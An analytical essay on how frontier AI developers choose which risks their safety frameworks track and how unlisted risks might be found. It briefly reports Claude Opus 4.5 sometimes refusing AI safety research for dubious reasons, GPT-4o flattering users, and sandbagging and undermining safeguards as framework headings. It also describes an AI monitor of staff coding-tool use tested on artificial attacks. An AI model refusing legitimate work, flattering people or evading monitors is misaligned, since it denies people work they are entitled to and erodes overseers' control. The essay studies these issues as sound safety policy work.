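A shared list also lets outsiders compare the bodies that use it, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out. SaferAI's researchers scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, but a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would score 54%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that when one company makes a commitment, others find it harder to call that commitment impractical. Such comparisons would be much less informative if each company tracked entirely different dangers.

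A short list also makes better use of scarce experts. Few people can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus, and a company that divided its budget among 30 dangers might not be able to hire any of them. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to "go deep" in each category, and it expected safeguards designed for one kind of danger to reduce the need for broader restrictions that disrupt everything else.

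Anthropic argues for a short list because the alternative means "spreading ourselves thin", and adds that safeguards developed for a few risks will often be partly useful against others. Its experience with biology gives the second point some support. To meet its own standard, Anthropic developed more accurate filters for users' questions and the model's answers, and some other companies then introduced similar ones. Much of that work should carry over to other kinds of misuse, since a company that can reliably block one subject will find it easier to block another. Protection against theft of the model helps with nearly every kind of misuse, but neither it nor the filters do much about a chatbot that makes lonely people lonelier.

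OpenAI once had a more ambitious reason for keeping its list short. In 2023 it tried to find the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Its argument was that many disasters depend on the same few abilities, so testing for those abilities can warn a company of a danger it never listed. A coup that relied on hacking, for example, would set off the cyber tripwire. But removing anything from a minimal set leaves a gap, and OpenAI has since demoted replication and nuclear weapons and removed persuasion. Either the 2023 list was longer than necessary or the current one is too short for this purpose.

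Agreement on a list also helps governments, because legislators can write laws using terms that companies already use. It matters even more for safeguards that no company can build alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that when its models reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. It now says this mostly didn't happen, because its test results were too ambiguous. A shared list has therefore not been enough to get companies and governments to agree on what to do, though it is hard to see how governments could agree without one.

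The lists may also be similar because they are right. If a new pandemic is among the worst things a model could help someone cause, competent people will list it whether or not they have read anyone else's list.

These are strong reasons to keep the listed categories and to keep defining them in similar ways, but much weaker reasons for everyone to stop looking elsewhere. Companies can compare test results and pool virologists without agreeing on where the next danger might come from. Anthropic's argument is about how one company should divide its effort. It doesn't follow that dozens of companies, institutes and research groups should all divide theirs the same way. If a few of them studied neglected risks full-time, none would have to divide its effort among too many risks.

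### What has added a category so far

SaferAI reviewed twelve frameworks from AI developers, and all scored 10% or less for committing to find new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that adversarial testing might reveal some, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve frameworks described a process meant to find them. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company that looks for new risks without promising to would also score badly.

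| Way of finding unlisted risks | Category it added | What else came of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code's duty to search for further risks | None known | OpenAI's legal framework has only the four risks that the code names |
| OpenAI's process for "unknown unknowns" | None known | OpenAI's 2025 revision had some new headings, but it did not credit the process |
| OpenAI's Research Categories | None promoted to a gate | Five known risks stay under study |
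| Google DeepMind's own research | Harmful manipulation, 2025 | Tests for manipulation |
| Google's Tracked Capability Levels | No new area of risk | Earlier warning in areas Google already covered |
| Monitoring after release | None known | New safeguards and rules outside the frameworks |
| Outside review | None known | A behavior that Anthropic had missed |

OpenAI's process for "unknown unknowns" was the most explicit attempt to find risks missing from the list. Under the 2023 framework, one team had to keep looking for new kinds of catastrophic risk and make the case for adding them. The team was also supposed to send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board, and OpenAI created a fast track for dangers that developed suddenly. The framework did not change until April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and no new category appeared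 in those roughly 16 months. OpenAI has not published the reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the team searched hard and found nothing or had little time to search.

The 2025 revision added headings for sandbagging and undermining safeguards. OpenAI credits the revision to its own research, outside experts and other companies' updated frameworks, but does not mention the search for unknown unknowns.

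The Research Categories work more like a waiting list. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the five as "current focus areas", so OpenAI can presumably add others, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the latest findings on each. But 19 months later, none of the five had become a gated category. The list can keep known risks from being forgotten, but it can't help with a risk that nobody has thought of. OpenAI also left persuasion off the list, even though it knew about that risk.

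The one clear success is at Google DeepMind, where research led the company to add harmful manipulation, a danger its first framework had left out. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold for this danger builds on the company's own research into how AI models manipulate people.

The timing also shows how differences between developers' lists can help. Zvi Mowshowitz had valued the inclusion of persuasion in OpenAI's first framework partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. None of the three leading developers had a threshold for manipulation in the five months between OpenAI dropping the category and Google DeepMind adding its threshold. That might still be true if Google DeepMind had followed OpenAI's example, as companies sometimes do.

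Flynn and colleagues say Google's Tracked Capability Levels are for spotting "potential less extreme risks sooner" in certain areas. These levels lower the threshold at which Google starts to pay attention, but they cover subjects it was already working on.

The EU code's open-ended search for risks has not visibly added anything at OpenAI, though other companies that signed the code may have found further risks. The code's fixed list has had more effect, since OpenAI followed it when adding harmful manipulation to its legal framework. This small amount of evidence suggests that telling a company to consider a particular neglected risk works better than telling it to look for risks in general.

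Monitoring is limited because people usually have to specify what a monitor should look for. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes an AI monitor that checks samples of what its staff do with its coding tool. The monitor flagged around 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. In an early test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, but the examples could include only attacks that somebody had imagined.

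Anthropic also says its staff are less likely to investigate strange behavior that is rare and has "no clear path to catastrophe". This is a reasonable way for a busy team to set priorities, but a new kind of danger may well fit that description at first, because nobody has yet worked out how it could lead to catastrophe.

Events during testing or after release have sometimes changed what companies do. An update that made GPT-4o flatter users led OpenAI to promise that it would treat bad behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, and the break-ins of 2026 led it to monitor far more of its training. OpenAI's planned revision of its framework may add a category for such break-ins, but that category would come after the harm had occurred.

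Outside reviewers sometimes notice things that a developer has missed. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 would sometimes refuse to take part in AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic had not noticed this, but learned of it before release and disclosed it. The behavior was rare and easy to get around, so it hardly called for a new category. Anthropic's policy also provides for expert reviewers who see its risk reports with few or no redactions. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review and that it was running pilots. Those reviewers could add more variety if Anthropic asked them which risks the report should have covered.

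### Deliberate variety

Safety institutes could divide the neglected risks among themselves. One might study failures that arise when many AI agents interact, another users' emotional dependence on AI, and a third hidden loyalties in models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes would be a natural place to arrange this, and the work needn't involve military secrets. A small institute that can't afford a biology laboratory might become the leading authority on one of these risks.

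The main drawback is that coverage of each risk would depend on a single institute. If that institute had a weak team, lost its funding or came under political pressure, nobody else would be covering the risk. This could easily happen, since the US center has had three names in three years and has stopped publishing its research. Assigning each risk to two institutes in different countries would help, but the network could then cover only half as many risks with the same staff.

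Another option is to let outside evaluators choose their own threat models. Developers usually invite them to test for particular dangers and often give them little time. A developer could instead reserve a tenth of each evaluator's time and access for whatever the evaluator thinks the company has overlooked. Similarly, Anthropic plans to publish risk reports every three to six months, and it could let an outside reviewer pick one unlisted risk for each report. Over two years, that would cover four to eight risks.

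This would cost a developer little money, but it would take time from tests that are already rushed. The UK institute, for example, did not finish testing GPT-6 Astra on long tasks. Results from one evaluator's invented scenario would also be hard to compare with anyone else's. And the evaluators might differ less than they seem to, because many trained at the same few organizations and read the same papers, so they could still miss the same risks. Hiring some reviewers from outside AI safety, such as bank regulators or psychiatrists, would help, though they would need longer to learn how the models work.

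It would take even less work to have teams write their lists separately before reading anyone else's. The overlap would give a rough estimate of how many risks they had all missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team lists 12 severe risks and another lists 10, with eight in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. The two lists together contain 14 risks, so about one is missing. If only four were in common, the estimate would be 30, and about 12 would be missing.

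The method assumes that the teams work independently. If they have read the same papers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of missing risks will be too low. Some risks are also easier to think of than others, which has the same effect. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. A low estimate would not be very reassuring, though a high one would still be a clear warning.

All these proposals would produce more candidate risks than anyone could study properly. Nuclear analysts face the same problem, since in principle any combination of parts might fail together. The IAEA recommends a quick screening with cautious assumed values, followed by detailed analysis of the combinations that could affect the overall result. For AI, a few specialists could spend a week on each proposed risk, make pessimistic assumptions, and drop it if it still seemed minor. Pessimistic assumptions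 matter because requiring mature evidence would exclude the same risks that developers already leave out.

More searching also means more false alarms. If ten groups each studied a different speculative risk, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly calling it urgent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. A developer that had to stop a release for every alarm would soon stop inviting the groups. A better response to an alarm would be to have people who had no part in the first investigation run a second one, and to set a threshold for the risk only if they agreed it was urgent.
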